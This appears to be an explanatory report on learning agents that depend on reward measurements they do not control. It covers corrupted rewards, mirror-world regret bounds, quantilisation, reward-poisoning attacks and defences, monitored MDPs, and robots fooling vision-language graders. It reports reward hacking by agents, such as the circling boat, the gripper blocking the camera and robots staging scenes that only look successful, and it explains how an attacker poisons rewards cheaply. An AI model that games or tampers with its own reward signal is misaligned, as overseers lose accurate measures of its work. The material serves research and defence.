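# Agents whose objectives depend on measurements they do not control

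## What it means to depend on someone else's measurement

An agent is a system that chooses its actions based on a measured quantity. Examples include programs that bid for advertising space, robots that sort parcels, and thermostats that start the boiler when the temperature drops below a set level. Many agents cannot measure their own performance, so they rely on a number they are given, often by a third party such as a weather service or a company that sells software for grading answers. The agent acts on this number even when it is wrong.

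Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and error, makes this dependence explicit. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe an agent that, at each step, receives a description of its situation and picks an action. One step later it receives a description of its new situation and a number, the reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, and it learns by changing the policy to make the total reward as large as possible over the long run. In one example, an office robot that collects empty soda cans earns 1 for every can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. It has to learn from these rewards when to search, wait or recharge.

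Sutton and Barto treat anything an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also the computation of its reward, even if that runs inside the robot's own casing. The reward has to lie outside the agent because it defines the task. A mathematical model can safely assume that the agent cannot change how its reward is computed, but this may be false in a real installation, and an ordinary learning algorithm contains nothing that would detect the problem.

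The true reward is how well the agent did by the standard its designers meant, and the observed reward is the score it receives. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) links the two by a function that can differ from one situation to the next. The observed reward equals the true reward where the measurement works, but where it fails, a true reward of zero may be recorded as the maximum. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. In its example, the instruction is to write a solution that passes all test cases, and the true reward checks every case. The paper counts an answer as reward hacking whenever the observed reward exceeds the true reward. This definition excludes good answers that receive bad scores, although those scores also mislead a learner.

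### From a wire at an airport to a controller's score

Suppose a firm installs a learning controller in a house to save heating energy. The firm scores it by comparing the energy used with what the house should have needed in that weather, because mild days lower raw consumption regardless of how well the controller works. In this invented example, the house stays at 20°C and needs 5 kilowatt-hours a day for every degree of difference between indoors and outdoors. On a day at 5°C, the expected need is 75 kilowatt-hours, so if the controller used 70, it saved 6.7 percent. The outdoor temperature comes from the nearest airport weather station. If the station reports 3°C instead of 5°C, the expected need rises to 85 kilowatt-hours and the calculated saving to 17.6 percent, even though nothing in the house has changed.

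Real thermostats are scored in this way. Daken, Meier and Frazee developed a method that fits a separate thermal model to each home, using indoor temperatures and heating run times from the thermostat and public local weather data. According to ENERGY STAR, a product earns the US government's efficiency label only if the lower 95 percent confidence limit of its national average reduction in heating run time is at least 8 percent. The score is used to certify products, not to train them, but a vendor that tunes its software to pass is in much the same position as a learner. The fitted model probably also gives some protection against thermometer errors. If a thermometer read low by the same amount all winter, the error should largely cancel out, but an error that lasted only three weeks would not.

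The measurement chain from the air at the airport to the controller's score has five links: sensing, interpretation, recording, combination and delivery. The National Weather Service's 1998 user's guide to the automated stations shows what each involves.

- **Sensing.** A platinum wire sits in a stream of outside air, and its electrical resistance varies with the temperature.
- **Interpretation.** The instrument turns resistance into degrees about six times a minute and averages the samples into a one-minute value.
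- **Recording.** The station's computer checks each value against fixed limits, marks it as missing if it jumps more than 10°F from the last one, and stores the averages for 12 hours.
- **Combination.** The computer averages at least four valid values from the past five minutes and rounds the result to a whole degree Fahrenheit. Combination happens again at the firm, whose software joins the temperature to the heating meter.
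- **Delivery.** The figure goes out over data networks, radio and telephone lines, and ends up in the firm's database and then in the controller.

A reading is a single value from an instrument, a counter, a grader or a feed, and it can go wrong at any step between the source and the user. Delivery often causes confusion. *Wagering on ASOS Temperatures* (Herzmann, 2024) explains that the "top of the hour" temperature is actually taken at some minute between :50 and :59. Some websites also pass on values that have been converted from Fahrenheit to whole degrees Celsius and back, so 40°F becomes 4°C and then 39°F even when the transmission works correctly. Herzmann found this problem in 2016 and blanked out the near-real-time temperatures on the Iowa State University site rather than publish them.

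Different parties run different links in the measurement chain. The party that runs an instrument, pipeline or feed is its operator, and the party that puts an agent to work on the result is the deployer. The National Weather Service's *Welcome to ASOS* describes the stations as a joint effort with the Federal Aviation Administration and the Department of Defense. Thermostat vendors have no say in the stations, but they do run other links. A presentation by the US Department of Energy (2023) explains that vendors collect a year of hourly data from hundreds of thermostats and compute their own scores with software that the Environmental Protection Agency supplies. For reports due in February 2026, ENERGY STAR's *Connected Thermostats for Partners* prescribes the random number seeds for sampling homes, which leaves a vendor less room to choose a sample that improves its score.

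### The wrong quantity and the false reading

In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI describes training an agent on a boat-racing game with the game's score as the reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The game counted points correctly, but the designers had wrongly assumed that points would track progress in the race. Similarly, a heating controller scored only on saving energy will learn to leave the house cold, even if its meter is flawless.

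The two faults are worth separating because they need different remedies. A better instrument would not have helped in either case, since the fault was in the choice of quantity, and choosing the quantity carefully does nothing about ice on a thermometer. Redundant measurement combines several readings of the same quantity so that the result can still be right if some are false. Authenticated measurement provides proof of who or what produced a reading and that nobody altered it afterwards. Both defend against false readings, but neither would have stopped the boat from circling, because it was pursuing the wrong quantity. Responsibility can also differ, since the deployer usually chooses the quantity while someone else may have produced the reading. The rest of this report deals with false readings.

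We can tell little about the cause of an agent's behaviour from the behaviour alone. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching exercise, an agent moves around a small grid with pits it should avoid. When the designers set the reward for a pit to +20, ending in the nearest pit became the best policy under the written rewards, and the agent learned it in all 10 runs. At +5, the best policy still avoided the pits, but the agent went into them anyway because it had not yet learned well enough. The designers at first mistook this for reward hacking too. A faulty sensor that scored the pit as the goal could also have produced the same behaviour.

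A workable way to tell a wrong quantity from a false reading is to ask whether the score would still have favoured the wrong behaviour if every link had done exactly what its operator promised. If so, the quantity was wrong; otherwise, the reading was false. The test does not settle every case. A working airport thermometer gives the temperature at the airport. For a house in a sheltered street some kilometres away, that is either a false reading of the local temperature or a true reading of a different one, depending on what the firm meant to measure. The same doubt arises indoors. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home heating trial in which the indoor sensor sat in the return air duct to capture the mixed air of the house, but someone in a cold back bedroom might say that this was the wrong quantity to measure.

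Errors in judgements by software are harder still to classify. A grader is a program, model or person that scores a language model's output during training, and a reward model is a trained model whose output serves as the observed reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) treats a vision model that judges whether an agent has finished a task as a noisy channel for the true answer, which makes its mistakes false readings. If such a judge favoured screens that merely looked finished, one could equally say that the designers had chosen the wrong quantity. Everitt and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, do not make this distinction. Their term "reward corruption" covers both the boat race and a house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The cause often makes no difference to a proof about what an agent can learn from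 bad scores, but it matters to whoever has to repair the system.

### Accidents, outsiders and the agent itself

Some false readings are accidents. The aviation magazine Flying lists insect damage, ice and birds among the things that disrupt automated weather stations, and rounding and software bugs also cause accidental errors. Many accidental errors scatter around the true value and average out over a winter, but a systematic error does not, because it recurs in the same circumstances. Dust on the mirror that the stations use to find the dew point would cause a systematic error, which is why, according to the National Weather Service guide, the station heats and recalibrates the mirror once a day.

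Other false readings come from outsiders with a stake in the number. Herzmann wrote about station temperatures because people had begun betting on them and were sending him many questions. A bettor does not know the heating controller exists, but anyone who warmed the airport thermometer to win a bet would also change the controller's score. Other outsiders target the agent itself. In reward poisoning, an outsider deliberately alters the rewards an agent observes in order to change what it learns. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) models such an attack on an agent in a wireless network. The attacker waits until the agent's recent rewards are high, then flips their sign or shrinks them, so that the agent learns that good actions are harmful. This attacker knows both the environment and the learning algorithm, which is more than most real outsiders would know.

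The agent itself can also distort the measurement. Suppose the firm stops using the airport station and hangs a thermometer outside the house, next to the heat pump's outdoor unit, which blows out cold air as it runs. Running the heat pump long and hard now chills the thermometer, which raises the expected need for heat and so improves the score. A learning controller could develop that habit by trial and error, without any intent. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) say an agent has an incentive to cause an event if it is able to cause it and the event raises the agent's observed reward. With the airport station, the controller doesn't meet the first condition.

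Here, tampering means interference by an outsider or the agent with a link of the chain that changes the reading without a matching change in the thing measured. Usage varies. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues separates tampering from "gaming", in which the agent exploits a reward function as written. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) classes interference with sensors as specification gaming, and lists direct changes to the reward calculation as a separate form. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) deals with a system that manipulates several measurements together to create the illusion of a good result. A second thermometer beside the same heat pump would not rule this out.

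Sometimes an agent receives no measurement. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, study agents that cannot see their reward because a supervisor has left, a sensor has broken, or nobody measures the reward once the system is in service. In their model, a monitor passes on either the true reward or nothing, never a false value. The agent's task stays the same when the reward is hidden. Because the agent can tell when a reward is missing, it can allow for this. Their algorithm tries an action enough times to see whether a reward ever appears, and if none does, it assumes the worst about that action.

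Real measurement chains tend to hide missing readings. Under the National Weather Service guide, a station without enough valid values reuses its latest good average for up to 15 minutes before reporting nothing. This is sensible for air temperature, which changes slowly. A cruder pipeline might replace a missing value with a false reading of zero. On the 5°C day above, that would raise the expected need to 100 kilowatt-hours and the saving to 30 percent.

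### During training and during use

A false reading does more lasting damage if it arrives while the controller is still learning. Suppose ice makes the station read low during a week when the controller is trying a new schedule with extra heating before dawn. The error raises the schedule's score, so the controller keeps heating before dawn even after a technician clears the ice. It continues until later readings outweigh that week, or indefinitely if the firm stops the training first. If a false reading arrives after training has ended, the controller heats too much for an hour, until the next correct reading.

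NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise divides attacks on machine learning into poisoning during training and altered inputs after deployment. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that training-time attackers try to make the agent learn a policy of their choosing, but do not always have access to its training. The two kinds of attack are harder to separate when an agent keeps learning after deployment, because each reading then both guides a decision and alters later ones.

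The same instrument can affect both an agent's choices and its score. The heating controller in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives the indoor temperature as an input, and its reward depends partly on comfort, so a bad indoor sensor could distort both its choices and its score. The controller can only nudge the thermostat setting within a safe range, which limits the effect of one bad input. Some decisions have no such limit, and a payment made on a false reading may be large and hard to reverse.

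Several systems in later sections follow fixed rules and do not learn. A loan contract adjusts its interest to a published benchmark. An automated contract pays out when a price feed (often called an oracle), a service that supplies it with prices or other outside facts, reports a value past a threshold. A false reading cannot change the rules these systems follow. Because large sums have depended on their readings, they can still provide evidence of who falsifies measurements, which link in the measurement chain they attack, how well redundant and authenticated measurement resists people with money at stake, and what legal duties operators have. Only the learning systems can show how an error grows once an agent starts to adapt to it.

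## How a false reading becomes wrong behaviour

Suppose a program sends a delivery van down one of ten routes each day and receives a score for the trip. The routes' true values run from 0.50 to 0.59 in steps of 0.01, and each score carries a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. That is more than twice the gap between the best route and the worst, so after one trip on each route the program's ranking is close to useless. But random errors tend to cancel out. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so after 100 trips on a route it falls to 0.02. The program may still mistake the second or third best route for the best and lose 0.01 or 0.02 a trip, but more readings will correct this.

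Suppose a badly placed sensor also adds 0.2 to every score on the worst route. The average for that route settles near 0.70 and the best route's near 0.59, so the program keeps sending the van down the worst route and loses 0.09 a trip. More readings only increase its statistical confidence in the wrong choice. A dispatcher who ignored the scores and picked routes at random would lose half as much on average, 0.045 a trip.

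The direction of the error also affects how much damage it does and how soon a repair is noticed. If the sensor on the worst route reads too high, the program sends the van there every day, so a repair shows up as a drop in the scores. A sensor that reads 0.2 too low on the best route does less damage, because the program picks the second-best route and loses only 0.01. But the van then stops driving the best route, so few new scores come in and a repair may go unnoticed for a long time.

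### The corrupt reward model

In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues put this problem into a general form. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent's surroundings. It has a finite set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each state, here between 0 and 1. A corrupt reward Markov decision process adds a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward $\dot R(s)$ into the observed reward $\hat R(s)$:

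$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

$C_s(r) = r$ on the nine routes with accurate readings, and $C_s(r) = r + 0.2$ on the worst route. The basic model includes only the systematic error and leaves out random noise, which averaging can deal with.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret. If $G$ is the expected total true reward that a policy collects over $t$ steps, the policy's regret is the highest $G$ that any policy could have reached in that world, minus its own. An agent usually doesn't know which world it is in, so they look at its worst-case regret, which is its highest regret across the possible worlds. The agent cannot calculate its regret because it never sees the true reward, $\dot R$.

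### Mirror worlds

Without some assumption about the corruption function, no agent can do well in every world. The proof of this "no free lunch" theorem pairs each world with a mirror image. Take any world with true reward $\dot R$ and corruption $C$. In its mirror image, every true reward is upside down, and the corruption function turns it the right way up again before doing whatever it did before:

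$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x).$$

The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, because

$$C^-_s(\dot R^-(s)) = C_s(1 - (1 - \dot R(s))) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it acts the same way. The two true rewards at each step add up to 1, so if the agent collects a true total of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror world.

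Let $M$ and $m$ be the largest and smallest totals that any policy could collect in the original world. The agent's regret there is $M - G$. In the mirror world the best possible total is $t - m$, so its regret is $(t - m) - (t - G) = G - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$ whatever the agent does, so at least one is $(M - m)/2$ or more. If the original world is the one where $M - m$ is largest, that difference is the most regret any policy could suffer in any world. So every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

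In the mirror world of the ten-route example, the route with the inflated score is still worth 0.50, but the others are now worth between 0.41 and 0.49, so it is the best. A program that trusts the scores loses 0.09 a trip in the original world and nothing in the mirror world. A program that distrusts the score of 0.70 and takes the route that scores 0.59 loses nothing in the original world and 0.09 a trip in the mirror world. Choosing a route at random loses an average of 0.045 a trip in either world, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss in both.

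The mirror world is strange because the instruments on nine of the routes are inverted and record 0.41 as 0.59. The theorem holds only if every possible corruption function is allowed, so it does not apply when a deployer can rule out this inversion. Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, and take it as a reason to spell out how observed and true reward are related, which an agent cannot work out from its scores alone.

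### Aiming at the true reward is not enough

A Bayesian agent might do better, because it can treat the observed reward as evidence and aim at the true reward. It begins with a probability for each possible world, updates the probabilities as readings arrive, and picks the policy with the highest expected true reward. Everitt and colleagues assumed conditions that favour such an agent. Some states are certain to be uncorrupted, and at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay wherever it likes. High true rewards are also common: at least half the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least 90 percent have 0.1 or more, and so on.

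Even then, for any number of corrupt states from two upwards, there are sets of worlds in which the Bayesian agent's worst-case regret approaches

$$1 - \frac{1}{|S^{\text{risky}}|}$$

per step, where $|S^{\text{risky}}|$ is the number of risky states. With ten risky states that is 0.9, when the maximum conceivable is 1. An ordinary agent that simply chases observed reward does equally badly.

The proof again relies on two worlds that look alike. Once the agent has visited every state, it prefers one of them, $s^*$, and stays there. Now construct a world with the same observed rewards in which $s^*$ really has the lowest true reward, $1/|S^{\text{risky}}|$, while the state with the lowest reading really has a reward of 1. This takes only two corrupt states. The agent has seen nothing that separates this world from the one it believes in, so it stays at $s^*$ forever. (The argument needs the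 agent to have a strict favourite once it has seen everything, which is true of almost all starting beliefs.)

This is a worst-case result, and it is easy to overinterpret. A Bayesian agent does as well as any agent could on average over the worlds it considers plausible, and if its beliefs are sound, it should rarely encounter the world used in the proof. That may be good enough when errors are accidental, such as those caused by dust on a sensor, but it is much less reassuring when someone who knows which reading the agent favours can choose where to introduce the error.

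A falsely high reward reading goes uncorrected because this kind of agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state. If the agent can also learn about that reward from enough other states, it can use the majority of the reports to determine the true value, as the section on measuring the same thing several times explains.

### Errors that stand out

Another way round the no-free-lunch theorem is to assume that false readings look different from true ones. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states, while corrupt readings appear as spikes. Under a given measure of distance, the true rewards of two states should never differ by more than the distance between them. The algorithm ranks states by how badly they break this rule, then removes them,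 worst first, until no violations remain. For each removed state, the agent uses the lowest reward that the rule allows given the remaining states.

The test used a grid of 25 cells, where true rewards rose from 6 at the start to 10 at the goal and two corners falsely read 11. A standard learning algorithm went straight to a false corner and collected a true reward of 48 per episode. With the detector, the algorithm collected 64, as much as an agent trained on the true rewards, but it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes to learn. In a second grid, the false cells lay across the path to the goal, which broke a condition of the proof, but the agent still collected 64.

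The method depends on knowing how far apart two states are in the relevant sense, and on the error being abrupt. It would probably catch a score of 0.70 on a route whose neighbours all score about 0.5. It would miss a thermometer that always reads two degrees low, because a constant error produces no spike.

### Choosing at random among good options

A quantilising agent picks at random among the options that score well, instead of taking the one that scores best. It does this without trying to identify the false readings. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the summary in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the concern was with agents that maximise a score which leaves out things people care about, such as a stock-trading program that takes no account of whether it crashes the market. Everitt and colleagues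 applied the idea to corrupt rewards.

If the van program chooses evenly among all routes that score at least 0.56, it has five candidates, which are the inflated route and the four best. Their true values average 0.56, so the program loses an average of 0.03 a trip, compared with 0.09 if it takes the top score. When no score is inflated, the same rule loses 0.015 a trip, while taking the top score loses nothing.

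The general bound follows the same reasoning. Let $p$ be the fraction of states that are corrupt, and let the agent choose evenly among states with an observed reward of at least $\delta$. Suppose good rewards are plentiful enough that a share $1 - \delta$ of all states clears this threshold. Then at most $p/(1-\delta)$ of the candidates are corrupt. Even if those are worth nothing, the others are worth at least $\delta$ each, so the agent can expect at least $\delta\,(1 - p/(1-\delta))$ per step. The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{p}$, and it limits the average regret to

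$$1 - (1 - \sqrt{p})^2.$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. This bound rises to 0.36 for one state in 25 and 0.53 for one in ten.

Quantilising relies on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues tested it on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile read 1 but was worth 0, and either one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9. With four goal tiles, an ordinary learner spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of about 0.01. The quantilising agent, which picks at random among tiles that read above a threshold and stays on the one it picks, averaged 0.77 with the recommended threshold of 0.8. With one goal tile, it averaged only 0.05, far below the 0.45 that an even choice between the two high-scoring tiles should give. Results also varied widely between runs, as one would expect when each run depends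 on a single choice of tile.

The agent also has to randomise over where its reward comes from. Many learning algorithms already take a random action now and then, but if most actions lead to the corrupt state, random ones will usually lead there too. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that randomises over reward sources when the agent cannot stay where it is, but it must first evaluate every possible fixed policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

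### Poisoning on purpose

In reward poisoning, unlike in the cases so far, an attacker chooses where the errors fall. One question is how much the attacker must falsify, which is usually measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the reward, $\sum |r - \hat r|$, where $r$ is the reward the agent should have received and $\hat r$ is the one it got.

An attacker can cause a large loss by making small changes to the measurements. Suppose the van's sensors now work, and a rival wants the van on the worst route, which scores 0.50. The rival only has to lower the score to 0.40 whenever the van tries another route. If the program tries each of the other nine routes 100 times before giving up on them, the changes add up to 135, and the rival needs to make no more after that. Over a million trips, the program loses about 90,000.

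*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) works out when an attacker can make an agent follow a chosen target policy by tampering with its rewards. It studies linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features that describe each state and action. An attack counts as efficient if the agent follows the target in almost all episodes while the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The test is to look for a false reward function, also linear in the features, that meets two conditions in every state the target policy reaches. It must leave the reward for the target's action unchanged, and it must make that action better in the long run than every alternative by some margin $\epsilon$. A standard optimisation program finds the largest possible margin, $\epsilon^*$.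 An efficient attack is possible if $\epsilon^*$ is above zero and impossible otherwise. When it is impossible, the amount of tampering in a successful attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a standard learner with no defences.

The resistance comes from the learner's features, as a simple case shows. Suppose a learner rates three driving speeds for a van, and its features place medium halfway between slow and fast. Whatever rewards it receives, its estimate for medium will lie halfway between the other two, so it can never rate medium above both. An attacker who wants the van to drive at medium speed would have to keep tampering with the rewards. One who wants it to drive fast probably would not, so the learner resists a particular goal rather than attackers in general.

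Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on three simulated control tasks, after training a model to describe each task in linear features. In one task, the attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards. Where the test predicted that little tampering would be needed, the attack achieved its goal in 97 to 100 percent of cases. Where it predicted resistance, the attack failed in 88 to 93 percent of cases, so it succeeded in roughly one "robust" case in ten, which is a lot for anyone relying on the label. The label also applies to the learned description rather than the task itself, since the same task came out vulnerable in some training runs and robust in others. The exact result assumes that the attacker knows the environment fully. For an attacker who has to estimate it, the researchers prove that, under further conditions, the total tampering needed can still grow more slowly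 than the number of episodes.

### A defence for agents that learn from their recent record

Some agents keep learning after training without any change to their internal settings. In this process, called in-context learning, they infer what to do next from a record of their recent actions and rewards, much as a language model picks up a pattern from examples in a prompt. An attacker who falsifies rewards during use can therefore still change what such an agent does.

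In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026; first released in 2025) trained an agent alongside a population of attackers. The attackers learned to lower the agent's true reward by falsifying its scores, and the agent learned to identify the best action from the falsified record. In the main test, the agent chose among five options 500 times, and the attacker could alter the score about 40 percent of the time. The table gives the total regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

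| Learner | No attack | Random alterations | Attacker trained against this learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| A robust method that discards extreme scores | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| In-context learner, undefended | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| In-context learner, trained against attackers | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

The defence is easily the best of the four against a skilled attacker, and it reduces performance only slightly when nobody attacks. It is narrowly the worst against crude random alterations, probably because it has learned what its own attackers tend to do. A cleverer attacker that watches the agent's record and adapts raised the defence's regret to 88.1. Training against adaptive attackers lowered this to 37.1 but raised regret without any attack to 21.3. One conventional learning method did almost as well as the defence in a small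 navigation task, though it needed many practice episodes first.

A more basic limit is that someone must supply the correct actions for training. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30 percent of these actions with the second-best ones, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. A deployer therefore needs practice tasks with trustworthy answers before the agent can learn to cope with untrustworthy ones.

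### When no reading arrives

A missing reading can also lead to wrong behaviour, even when the agent can tell that it is missing. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) describes a household robot whose owner is sometimes out. If the robot spills water while nobody is watching, it receives no penalty, but the spill is just as bad. The robot should not treat the lack of a penalty as approval, or conclude that breaking a sensor is a good way to avoid penalties.

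In one model, a monitor decides whether the agent sees a reward or a blank. The monitor has its own states, actions and penalties. The agent has to maximise the true reward, including any it does not see, minus the monitoring penalties. Most of this work assumes that the rewards the agent sees are never false, so its results do not carry over to corrupt rewards.

Missing readings undermine the usual way of exploring, which is to assume that anything untried is excellent until experience proves otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away. It sees what the coins are worth only after pressing a button that turns on monitoring, and pressing the button carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. It would have to press the button to discover its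 mistake, but the penalty makes doing so seem wasteful.

Sometimes no button exists, and if even one reward can never be seen, the agent may be unable to tell apart two worlds that call for different behaviour, as with the mirror worlds above. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of a choice between a snake, some gold bars, and a third option that hides either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. An agent that assumes the worst keeps taking the gold, even if the treasure is there. If it assumes the worst too early, it may also give up on rewards that are merely hard to see. Their algorithm therefore sets aside some time to look for unseen rewards, and they prove a limit on how much experience it needs.

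Another approach is to predict the missing rewards from the visible ones. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained a neural network to do this and let a simulated plant-watering robot learn from the predictions. When the robot incurred a penalty for asking to see its rewards, it soon learned the task and stopped asking. A version that counted each missing reward as zero never stopped asking, presumably because watering seemed to earn nothing unless the reward was visible. When rewards were visible only in the left half of the room, the robot watered the plants on the right about as well as those on the left. Its predictions were correct because the plants were much the same on both sides, but strictly speaking the problem has no solution, since nothing the robot saw ruled out that plants on the right should stay dry.

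In the 2025 preprint of the same work, Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the unmonitored half, where watering one carried a one-point penalty that the robot never saw. The robot watered them about as often as the other plants, although they looked different in its input. The false values came from the robot's own reward model, not from the monitor, and a robot that optimises against such a model can amplify its errors, as the next section describes. When the robot instead planned for the most pessimistic of ten reward models, drawn at random from 500 trained ones, its watering of one unfamiliar kind of plant fell to about a fifth, while familiar plants got slightly more water than before. This caution depends on the models disagreeing about the unfamiliar plant, so it would fail if they all made the same mistake.

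## Robots scored by sensors and cameras

A robot arm learning to open a drawer needs a score after each attempt. In a simulator, a program can look up how far the drawer moved, but in a real room the deployer can fit a position sensor, ask a person to watch, or use a camera and software that interprets the pictures. Physical sensors can fail, as one did on the Boeing 737 MAX (see the section on who answers for false readings), and a sensor fitted to one drawer can't score a different task. Few people are willing to watch thousands of attempts. Developers increasingly use a camera and a trained model because together they can score almost any task that someone can describe in a sentence. The reward then depends on where the camera stands, which video frames the software selects, and how the model turns those frames into a number.

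OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches pairs of short clips and picks the better one. A program fits a reward model to these choices, and the agent learns to score well on that model. Training a simulated backflip took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time. But a simulated robot meant to grasp objects learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The developers added thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth. This fix changed the scene but not the learning method, and it depended on someone noticing the problem, which is less likely when no person watches the clips.

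### Reward models built by others

Today the robot is often scored by a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The deployer usually gets this model from someone else. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, released two such models for anyone to use. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, released another, which takes an instruction and at least ten frames and returns a probability that the robot succeeded. A thousand of these judgements cost about 19 cents in computing time.

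A deployer who uses such a model takes on its errors, and may not know where they occur. RoboJev's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 95.2 percent on a type of arm it had trained on, but 78.2 percent on videos from unfamiliar laboratories and robots. The general model it was built from did slightly better on those videos, at 79.4 percent. Other AI models labelled about a fifth of RoboJev's training examples, so it may have learned mistakes that those models share. Some videos also don't show clearly whether the robot succeeded. The person labelling 200 clips from public collections found 65 too ambiguous to judge.

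Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 videos of real robots. Each video had a human-checked score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, had an average error of 0.91. Accuracy also varied between collections of videos, with GPT-5's average error ranging from 0.28 on one to 1.37 on another.

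The mistakes are easy for a person to see. In one video, the gripper slumps to the right of a drawer handle and the drawer stays closed, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the robot pulls the drawer open, and the model gave it a 2. In a third, the robot is still holding a toy monkey above the towel it should have put it on, and the model gave it a 5. Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe the first video. The description included the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box, neither of which is clearly visible. They suggest that the model fills in a typical story from partial evidence.

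They also used the scores to train a real arm on two tasks that were not in RoboReward's training data. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move the toy monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

With so few trials, the difference between 80 and 90 percent is only two attempts, but the gap between the two models is large. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on stored videos and the success of robots trained with that model. They conclude that this accuracy is a good guide to a model's usefulness. It probably is a good guide to the success rate, but it can miss other things the robot learns to do.

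### Attempts that only look successful

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, built a reward model to serve as the only source of reward. At each step, the model receives the goal in words, the first video frame, the most recent frames and its own previous estimate. It writes a short passage about what has changed and what remains to be done, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100. A program clips and scales this score to produce the reward. When the model runs less often than the robot acts, the program interpolates values for the steps in between.

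The robots began with random movements and had no demonstrations. They reached a success rate of at least 50 percent on 24 of 40 tasks across four simulated environments and a real tabletop. They reached that rate on 7 tasks when GPT-5 supplied the reward and on 5 when Gemini did.

Schroeder and colleagues compared the progress each model reported with the robot's true success. When training with GPT-5 or Gemini failed, reported progress was usually high and true success close to zero. The robots had learned to arrange the camera or the objects so that the model gave a high score. One recurring error was to count an object hidden from view as lifted. This resembles the 2017 grasping problem, except that the evaluator was software instead of a person. When training with SOLE-R1 failed, both figures were usually low because the reward was too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from.

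A manual review of 100 recorded attempts gives a rough idea of why the models failed. The table shows the main error as a share of each model's failures.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as a first contact or a latch opening | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Unclear state of an object in an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
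| Credit for looking close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the video contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

SOLE-R1's typical failure is preferable because a robot that learns nothing and gets low scores will prompt someone to investigate, whereas a robot that gets high scores without doing the task may go into service. But Schroeder and colleagues warn that robots can still exploit SOLE-R1's errors in unfamiliar settings.

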